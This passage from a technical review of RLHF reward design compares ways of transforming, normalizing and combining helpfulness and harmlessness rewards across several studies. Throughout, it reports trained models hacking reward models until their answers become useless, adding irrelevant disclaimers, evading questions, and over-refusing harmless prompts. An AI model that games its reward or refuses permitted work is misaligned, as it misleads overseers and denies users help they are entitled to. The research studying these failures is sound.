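Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. The smaller change is safer because the reward model probably cannot reliably distinguish two such responses.

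Adding transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities, because log p + log q = log(p × q). If judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum is the log of the probability that the response is good in both ways. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each measure, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total. The transformed sum is higher for the balanced response, which has an 81% chance of being good on both measures, compared with 45% for the other.

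The same approach reverses the ranking in the earlier medical example, where the reckless answer scored 4.15 and the careful one 3.95. A classifier trained on single labels estimates the probability that an answer is safe, so the log of that probability can be added directly to the sum. With a helpfulness reference of 3, the careful answer gets log 0.95 + log sigmoid(0) = −0.74, and the reckless one gets log 0.15 + log sigmoid(1) = −2.21.

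Under pure routing, the transformation also shifts weight between categories. If the spreads are small and equal, a category whose responses are 95% likely to be good gets only a tenth as much weight per prompt as a category at 50%. Choosing a reference therefore partly sets the category's weight, and a stricter reference keeps the category influential for longer.

The derivation assumes that the raw scores are calibrated. If a source's margins are twice as wide as they should be, the function flattens too early above the reference. Dividing the centred score by T before applying the function would correct this.

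### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half for reinforcement learning. The language model was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, which they first trained on the preferred helpfulness responses. They then ran PPO for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty.

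The first set of runs used each reward alone. The harmlessness reference was a variation of "I can't answer that". The helpfulness reference was the predicted 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses, from a predictor trained on 64 sampled responses per prompt. A larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model evaluated the results, and the transformed reward scored higher on both measures at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a therapist or doctor.

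Centring alone performed like the raw reward, and the log-sigmoid without a reference performed worse. The second result makes sense because a raw score of zero has no fixed meaning.

The second set of runs combined the two rewards, using only helpfulness prompts. The baseline was

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

with w from 0.1 to 0.9. The best value was 0.6 in reinforcement learning and 0.5 in a simpler test, which sampled up to 191 responses and kept the highest-scoring one. The transformed rewards had no weights. Their references were the starting model's median scores, except that helpfulness used the 75th percentile in reinforcement learning.

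A response counted as a success if the larger reward models scored it above the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum had a higher success rate than the best weighted sum in both tests. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain close to the starting model to the logical AND, because there was little reward hacking at that point. Further away, the weighted sum's performance fell as the model exploited the rewards, and the gap grew. At a KL divergence of about 14, the transformed rewards also produced more responses with similar helpfulness and harmlessness scores, while the weighted sum produced more that were strong on one and weak on the other.

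Trying nine values of w let the baseline correct for up to a ninefold difference in units in either direction, so the improvement probably came from the curve of the transformation and the references for each prompt. The experiment is weaker evidence about routing, because every response received both rewards.

### Utility-inspired transformations

A related method borrows from the economics of diminishing returns, in which the first loaf of bread is worth more than the tenth. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, choose a threshold τ for an acceptable score and transform the reward differently on either side:

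- above τ: U(r − τ + 1), where U(v) = (v^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or log v if γ = 1
- below τ: c × (r − τ)

A larger γ flattens the curve faster above the threshold, and a larger c penalizes low scores more. A small search gave τ = 0, γ = 1 and c = 2. With these values, an improvement from −1 to 0 is worth 2 points, one from 0 to 1 is worth 0.69, and one from 3 to 4 is worth 0.22.

They transformed only the harmlessness score and added it to the raw helpfulness score, while the baseline added the two raw scores. Each run trained Gemma 2B on helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model compared the responses. In the table, 50% means equal to the baseline, and a tie counts as half a win.

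| Transformation of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Log above 0, double slope below | 61% | 52% |
| Log above 0, normal slope below | 57% | 27% |
| No change above 0, double slope below | 57% | 59% |

The full method improved harmlessness without losing helpfulness. Of the harmlessness comparisons, 55% were ties, and the full method won 75% of the rest. The baseline model had learned to attach irrelevant disclaimers, including one about medical advice in a reply about hot dog toppings.

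The benefit of the logarithm is less clear. The simpler version in the last row has a higher average over the two columns, although the full method leads by one point if ties are excluded. The low helpfulness in the middle row is surprising, since reducing the penalty for harmful responses should, if anything, allow the model to be more helpful. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that this model often evaded questions.

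Another weakness of the comparison is that doubling the slope gives harmlessness more weight wherever its score is below zero, and no run tested a plain sum with a larger harmlessness weight. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, even though preference data do not determine the additive constant in each prompt's scores.

### Bounded rewards and judges that output probabilities

Later work by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, uses the probability (the sigmoid of the centred score) as the reward, without taking its log. They compared several transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on one preference reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

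| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Whitened with running statistics | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

The near-zero results come from models that exploited the reward until their answers became useless, and whitening did not prevent this. Bounded rewards did best, but only a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005) was used. In a separate test, a stronger penalty also reduced exploitation of raw scores.

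The sigmoid's advantage was smaller with GRPO than with PPO. On HH-RLHF, its final win rate with GRPO was about 62% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 52% for raw scores, but on Qwen3-4B it was 81%, compared with 84% for raw scores. Fu and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from steadier training of PPO's value network, and GRPO has no value network.

A sigmoid flattens at the bottom as well as the top, which is a drawback for safety. Two dangerous responses with centred scores of −3 and −6 differ by only 0.045 after a sigmoid but by 2.95 after a log-sigmoid. If every response to a harmful request is far below the reference, the sigmoid barely rewards the model for producing less dangerous ones.

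The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability of preferring A to B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" tie parts of the scale to absolute quality, so a low rating is supposed to mean a bad response on any prompt. Adding these labels changed average accuracy over four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. The labels give the scores a meaningful threshold with little loss of ranking accuracy, but they do not make the steps on the scale equal in size.

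Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, give the most direct test of a calibrated probability as a training reward. Their 27-billion-parameter judge estimates the probability that a mathematics answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They fitted two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then trained Qwen3-1.7B without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with a checker that used the reference answers gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. An ordinary judge built on the same base model reached 75.5%, not significantly different from the 76.8%. That judge was calibrated the same way, so the experiment does not show how much calibration contributed.

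### Equal probabilities, unequal stakes

Even a perfectly calibrated margin can misrepresent how much a preference matters. Suppose one source compares two essays that differ only by a typo, and 95% of people prefer the clean copy. Another compares a dangerous answer with a refusal, and 95% prefer the refusal. Both sources correctly assign a margin of about 2.9, so training pushes as hard against the typo as against the dangerous answer.

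People can agree almost unanimously about something trivial. Scores from a single source can also misrepresent the stakes. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on circumstances missing from the reward model's input, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of winning a comparison. This ranking can differ from a ranking by expected value. For example, medical advice might be slightly better than the alternative for 90% of patients but dangerous for the 10% with an allergy. If each labeller judges on behalf of one patient, the dangerous advice wins 90% of comparisons.

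Designers therefore still need to set explicit weights after calibration. If they decide that a dangerous answer matters 50 times as much as a typo, they can multiply the calibrated safety margin by 50. The weight keeps its meaning even if they later replace a reward model and fit a new temperature.

A whole-number weight can be interpreted as a number of independent judges, although Wang and colleagues see no clear interpretation for weights in their sum. If p is the probability that a judge finds the response safe, then 3 × log p = log p³, so a weight of 3 on safety is equivalent to requiring three independent judges to all find the response safe.

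When several rewards score the same response, overall preferences between responses can help calibrate the rewards against each other. *ReWorld* (2026), which scores generated videos, trains four reward outputs on separate criteria and adds a Bradley–Terry loss on their weighted sum. This pushes outputs with ranges such as 0.1 to 0.2 and 1 to 5 towards a comparable scale. Pure routing sends each prompt to only one reward source, so no preference pair compares a typo in an essay with the danger of a response to another request.

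### When the fit goes out of date

A temperature that fits a source's scores on one set of responses may stop fitting as reinforcement learning changes the responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an imperfect reward model is the best approximation only for the kind of responses it learned from, so even unlimited training data of that kind would not guarantee the best final model.

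Reward models may be most misleading on responses that differ only slightly from their training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found them overconfident on such responses but well calibrated on very different ones. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the predicted probability of beating the reference tracked the judged win rate up to about 80%, but less closely above that.

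In a mixture, such an error also changes the balance between categories. If the correct temperature for open-ended requests rises from 2 to 4 while the developers keep dividing by 2, that category's margins become twice as large as they should be. In the example, its effective weight would be 38% instead of 24%.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the judge's calibration during training. Over 100 steps on ordinary mathematics problems, its scores stayed slightly below the true success rate, with a calibration error of 0.074. When they trained on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the same fit became overconfident. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. With partial credit added for correct steps, correct answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32 compared with 1 for an exact checker.

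A fit from one domain can also fail in another. The mathematics fit reduced the main judge's calibration error in all four of the other domains tested, but it increased the ordinary judge's error in all four, for example from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. Fitting the main judge on 100 labelled code answers reduced its error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

Developers could therefore periodically label a small sample of the current model's responses in each category and refit the temperatures. This takes more work than updating the whitening statistics, which need only the scores.

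## Measured effects on helpfulness and harmlessness

A model that refuses too many harmless requests, or answers too many harmful ones, may have learned from badly balanced scores, the wrong prompts, or an inaccurate reward source. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to change only the normalization.

### What a clean test requires

A clean test would involve training the same starting model three times on one routed mixture, with the prompts, reward sources and declared weights held fixed. One run would use raw scores, another would whiten them over the batch, and the third would normalize each category separately. Each resulting model would then be tested for harmful compliance (how often it goes along with harmful requests), over-refusal, and the helpfulness of its answers to ordinary requests. All three measures are needed because a model can do perfectly on harmful compliance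 by refusing everything or on over-refusal by answering everything, and it could do well on both by giving everyone vague answers.

A comparison of training runs would also have to control for how far each run moves the model. Normalization changes the overall size of the advantages, so one run could look better only because it learned faster. Comparing the runs at the same KL divergence from the starting model would mostly correct for this.

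The test sets also have to be large enough to detect differences between runs. XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. At a refusal rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so two runs would need to differ by about four points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

None of the six studies in this section is such a test. Some change the prompts, the reward sources or the whole training method along with the balance between helpfulness and safety. Others score every response for both instead of routing prompts. The studies do show what happens when helpfulness or safety has too much influence.

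### Changing the weight of safety

An experiment in *Safe RLHF* comes close to a test of scale, although it sums rewards. The developers trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The score for training was

R − ν × C

with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The weight ν and the unit of the cost scores are interchangeable here. Setting ν to 100 gives the same total as setting it to 1 and using a cost model whose scores are 100 times as large. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when developers add two scores without checking their units.

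GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 or more made the model less harmful but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. These two thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, while the score spreads of the safety classifier and the reward model in the three-category example differ by a factor of twenty. The comparison did not measure over-refusal separately, so the loss of helpfulness could include both refusals and weaker answers.

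Under routing, a category's contribution to the update is its share of the prompts times its score spread, so changing the share should work much like changing the scale. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, varied the share. Their method, TARS, trains a small model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers. It routes prompts to two reward sources:

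- For a harmful prompt, a moderation classifier rates the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1 on several topics, such as violence and harassment. The reward is 1 minus the highest rating, or simply 1 if that rating is below 0.1.
- For a harmless prompt, the reward is the sigmoid of a preference reward model's score.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with the harmful share set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Any response in the wrong format received a reward of 0. They measured how often the model resisted four kinds of jailbreaking attack and how often it answered the harmless XSTest prompts.

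Raising the share of harmful prompts made the model safer, but the model also refused more harmless requests and reasoned less before answering. Going from 30% to 90% multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts by 21. With raw scores, a twentyfold change in reward spread would change the effective weights by about as much. The comparison is imperfect because raising the share also exposes the model to three times as many different harmful prompts. Supervised training and DPO, which learn from fixed responses, were mostly insensitive to the same change in prompt mix.

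### How safety training leads to over-refusal

A short refusal earns a high safety score on almost any harmful prompt, so the model can do well on the whole category by learning to refuse in general. Because the model uses the same parameters for harmless requests, it can start refusing those too, and only the scores on those requests discourage this.

In an extreme case reported in TARS, Kim and colleagues trained early runs on harmful prompts alone. The reward soon levelled off near its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused harmless and ambiguous requests as well.

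The TARS paper tested two remedies. The first, which became TARS, mixed in harmless prompts with their own reward source. The second scored the harmful prompts with the preference reward model, so that one source scored everything. Both remedies, and a combination of them, gave similar trade-offs between safety and compliance. Routing to two sources covered a wider range, including models that were safer but somewhat less compliant. The comparison therefore gives no clear evidence that a second reward source improves the trade-off itself. It also provides little evidence about the effect of reward scale, because the sources and the prompt mix changed between the setups, and GRPO cancels any difference in units when it divides by the group deviation.

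Adding harmless prompts that sound harmful, and rewarding helpful answers to them, did improve the trade-off. Refusals fell and safety stayed about the same.

The threshold of 0.1 in the safety reward may also have helped. It gives every answer rated below 0.1 the same reward, so group normalization cannot magnify trivial differences between good refusals. The researchers said they used the threshold to give the model more freedom to explore.

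*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal in larger models. The table gives its results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first three benchmarks count harmful responses, and XSTest counts refusals of harmless prompts.

| Version | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
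| Starting model | 52.3% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 0.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 18.8% | 7.7% | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Beacon, their method | 20.9% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Plain GRPO greatly reduced one model's harmful responses, but the model then refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. Three other models refused 0.8%, 2.0% and 6.4% of harmless prompts after plain GRPO.

Beacon has four parts. It drops the responses in each group with the least contrast in advantage, and it trains the model to imitate safe reference answers to harmful prompts. The other two parts treat harmful and harmless prompts differently. An extra KL penalty applies only to harmless prompts, and the reward depends on the category:

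- harmful prompts: safety
- harmless prompts: min(safety, average of safety, utility and honesty)

One reward model supplies all three scores. The minimum prevents a response from earning a high reward for safety alone. The next table shows how the last two parts affected over-refusal on Qwen3-8B, with the first two always present.

| Category-specific rewards | Extra KL penalty on harmless prompts | Over-refusal |
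|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.4% |
| No | Yes | 7.8% |
| Yes | No | 6.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2% |

With the KL penalty in place, the category-specific rewards reduced over-refusal from 7.8% to 1.2% (from about 20 of the 250 prompts to 3). This is good evidence that what the reward measures on harmless prompts affects over-refusal, but it doesn't show whether normalization helps, because the units stayed the same.

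The paper does not reliably show whether the change affected harmful compliance. It reports an average safety error of 2.36% for the version with 14.4% over-refusal. Elsewhere in the paper, that average covers four benchmarks, including over-refusal, so the 14.4% alone would make the average at least 3.6%.

Beacon's reward for harmless prompts also depends on where each score has its zero. Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety, 0.2 for utility and 0.7 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.8 on all three. The refusal's reward is 0.6 and the answer's is 0.8. If all the utility and honesty scores were 0.5 higher, the refusal's reward would rise to 0.9 and the answer's would stay at 0.8. Subtracting the group mean would remove such a shift from an ordinary sum, but here the shift reverses the ranking before the mean is subtracted.

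### How harmful compliance persists

A preference reward model trained for helpfulness usually favours complete and specific answers. If its scores dominate a sum, a dangerous answer can outscore a careful one, as in the earlier medical example. If they dominate a routed mixture, the model being trained can learn to comply with requests in general. The runs with ν at 0.01 and 0.5 are the most direct evidence of this failure. The TARS model with 10% harmful prompts is consistent with it, since that model answered the most harmless requests and resisted the fewest attacks.

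A single preference signal can produce a similar imbalance without explicit weights. In another comparison in *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers chose the better response overall instead of judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Training on those choices clearly improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less than training on the separate judgements did.

Harmful compliance can also persist when no helpfulness score competes with safety. Chen and colleagues trained models with GRPO on harmful prompts and a 0-or-1 safety reward. In half of the groups, all eight responses were unsafe, so those groups supplied no gradient. The unsafe responses to difficult prompts also became more varied during training. They attribute this to the entropy bonus in their loss, which rewards variety whether or not the responses are safe.

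No normalization method can recover a signal from eight identical scores, but imitating safe reference answers provides one. Adding this imitation step to the version of Beacon that only filtered responses raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%, but it also raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%.

### Normalizing rewards together or separately

Several of these studies compare GRPO, which adds the rewards and then normalizes the sum, with GDPO, which normalizes each reward before adding them. The prompts and reward sources stay the same, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of normalization order when rewards are summed.

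*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison on Qwen3-4B, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran it on Qwen2.5-3B. Both trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and scored every response with public reward and cost models. Their figures are averages over three sets of test prompts. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and averaged harmful compliance over three benchmarks.

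| Study | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Helpfulness score | 5.11 | 5.17 |
| Fang and colleagues | Harmlessness score | 6.41 | 6.44 |
| Liang and colleagues | Helpfulness score | 3.62 | 3.59 |
| Liang and colleagues | Harmlessness score | 4.62 | 4.60 |
| Chen and colleagues | Harmful compliance | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Over-refusal | 2.0% | 1.6% |

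The differences are small and do not consistently favour either method. A large mismatch could still be harmful, but none of these studies compared the two methods on scores whose spreads differed twentyfold. Fang and colleagues had already calibrated their scores with fixed statistics from 512 held-out prompts, and Chen and colleagues took all their scores from one reward model. The order of adding and normalizing makes little difference when two rewards already have similar spreads within each group.

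Fang's team found a larger effect from a different change. Their method, ORPG, computes a separate gradient for each reward and then combines the two:

1. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, ORPG partly evens out their lengths, so that the longer one has less control over the result. It then rescales the result to the length of the plain sum.
2. If they point in opposing directions, ORPG removes from each gradient the part that works against the other, then adds them.

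| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| Plain sum of the separate gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Step 2 only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Step 1 only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Most of the gain over the plain sum comes from evening out the gradients' lengths. The gradients rarely conflicted, so step 2 changed little. Even the plain sum beat GRPO by 0.28 points on harmlessness. Without clipping, adding two gradients is equivalent to adding two advantages, so this gain probably comes from clipping each reward's objective separately or from normalization. The separate-gradient runs divided the advantages by a standard deviation shared across the batch, while GRPO used each group's own, and no run isolates the effect of that difference.

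ORPG reduces a scale mismatch but doesn't remove it. For example, if one gradient is 20 times as long as the other because of its score unit, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, step 1 with the published settings lowers the ratio to about 14. The method therefore still needs scores that are already on a comparable scale.

Some of the measured gain in helpfulness and harmlessness could come from exploiting flaws in the reward models, because the same models supplied the training rewards and scored the test responses, and the training had no KL penalty. The researchers also did not measure over-refusal, so they might have missed a model becoming more cautious with harmless requests.

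### A learned weight

Three further designs try to avoid choosing a fixed exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. The oldest is the main method of *Safe RLHF*, which sets a limit on the average cost and adjusts the weight during training. The model trains on R − λ × C, and after each step

log λ ← log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α is a learning rate. When responses are too harmful on average, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the average is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

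In GPT-4's comparisons, the adaptive weight did better than all seven fixed weights, including the moderate weights of 1 and 2. A weight that changes during training can do things that no fixed weight can, but the comparison is not perfectly matched because only the adaptive version divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, which keeps the size of the loss steady.

The full project repeated the process three times with new preference data, and from the second round onwards it added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. On the developers' test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. They also rated the final model much more helpful. The new data contributed to those gains, so the results do not measure the effect of the learned weight alone.

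λ can in principle compensate for a change in the unit of the cost scores. If every cost and the limit were ten times as large, λ could settle at a tenth of its former value. But the unit still affects how fast λ reacts. With the first round's settings, λ would take about 90 updates to rise from 1 to 10 if the average cost stayed 1 point above the limit, and about 900 if it stayed 0.1 above.

The zero point of the cost scale matters because shifting every cost by 3 points has the same effect as moving the limit by 3. To set the zero point, the developers trained the cost model on safety labels as well as comparisons, so that harmful responses should score above zero and safe ones below. They used a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

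A limit on the average cost can also hide failures when harmless and harmful prompts are mixed. Suppose 70% of prompts are harmless and get responses with a cost of −10, while the other 30% are harmful and get responses with a cost of 5. The average is −5.5, well below the limit of −3, even though every harmful request gets an unsafe answer. Limiting the rate of violations instead, as the constrained method of Girgis and colleagues does, at least removes the dependence on the size of the costs. Computing that rate over harmful prompts alone would prevent the harmless ones from hiding the failures.

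The developers also tried using a safety classifier's logits as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. The learned weight should largely correct for a difference in units, so the classifier probably gave a worse training signal for some other reason.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, scores both helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

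reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer, which gets 0 for safety, earns nothing however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. For example, detailed instructions for building a bomb might earn 0.9 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful safety information 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This scoring discourages both harmful compliance and unhelpful refusals.

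In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with safe-completions and one with ordinary refusal training. An automated grader assessed their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Among safe responses, its average helpfulness was more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4 for malicious requests, and slightly higher for the other two kinds.

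Human reviewers compared the models on 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the other model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer responses they judged clearly unsafe. Reviewers found its response more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

The study carefully compares two approaches to safety training, keeping the architecture and the rest of the training data constant. But the new approach also changes the example answers the model first learns from, so the results do not show how much the multiplication contributes. Liang and colleagues tested multiplication on its own in their smaller experiment, and training on the product of the rewards gave almost the same results as training on the sum. Their scores came from preference-type reward and cost models, where zero does not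 mean a worthless or unsafe answer, so the product may have had little of its intended effect.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores makes the ranking independent of their units, because making every helpfulness score ten times as large also makes every product ten times as large. The ranking still depends on where each score's zero lies and how its values are spaced. Suppose a borderline answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while a refusal gets 0.4 and 1. The borderline answer ranks higher, with a product of 0.45 against 0.40. If a stricter grader gave the borderline answer 0.25 for safety, its product would fall to 0.23 and the refusal would rank higher.

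Like the sum of log-sigmoid rewards described earlier, the product lets a gain in one score offset a loss in the other, but in proportions instead of points. Doubling the helpfulness score makes up for halving the safety score. In a routed mixture, the spread of these products would still determine how much the safety category counts relative to mathematics, unless another step normalized it.

### Mixing policies instead of scores

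The method of Liang and colleagues, PRISM, never adds the rewards together. It trains one version of the model for each reward and another that represents poor responses. All the versions share the same parameters and differ only in a short learned prefix after the prompt. To choose each token, PRISM combines their raw outputs, or logits:

z = α₁ × z_helpful + α₂ × z_safe − γ × z_poor

where α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1. Subtracting z_poor steers the mixture away from responses that do badly on any reward. Developers can change the weights after training, at the cost of running several versions of the model for each token.

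Averaged over the three sets of test prompts, PRISM scored about 0.1 points higher than GRPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers did not vary the weights in this experiment. They varied them only for tool calling, where raising the weight of correctness, format or length improved the corresponding measure.

PRISM normalizes each reward within the group before training the version that learns from it, so changing a reward's unit has no effect, although near-ties count as much as large differences. But every version except the one for poor responses updates the shared parameters, so a reward that produces larger gradients can still influence them more. The effect of the weights also depends on scale, because they multiply logits. If training moves the safety version further from the starting model than the helpfulness version, its logits will differ more between tokens, and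 it will have more influence on the output at the same weight.
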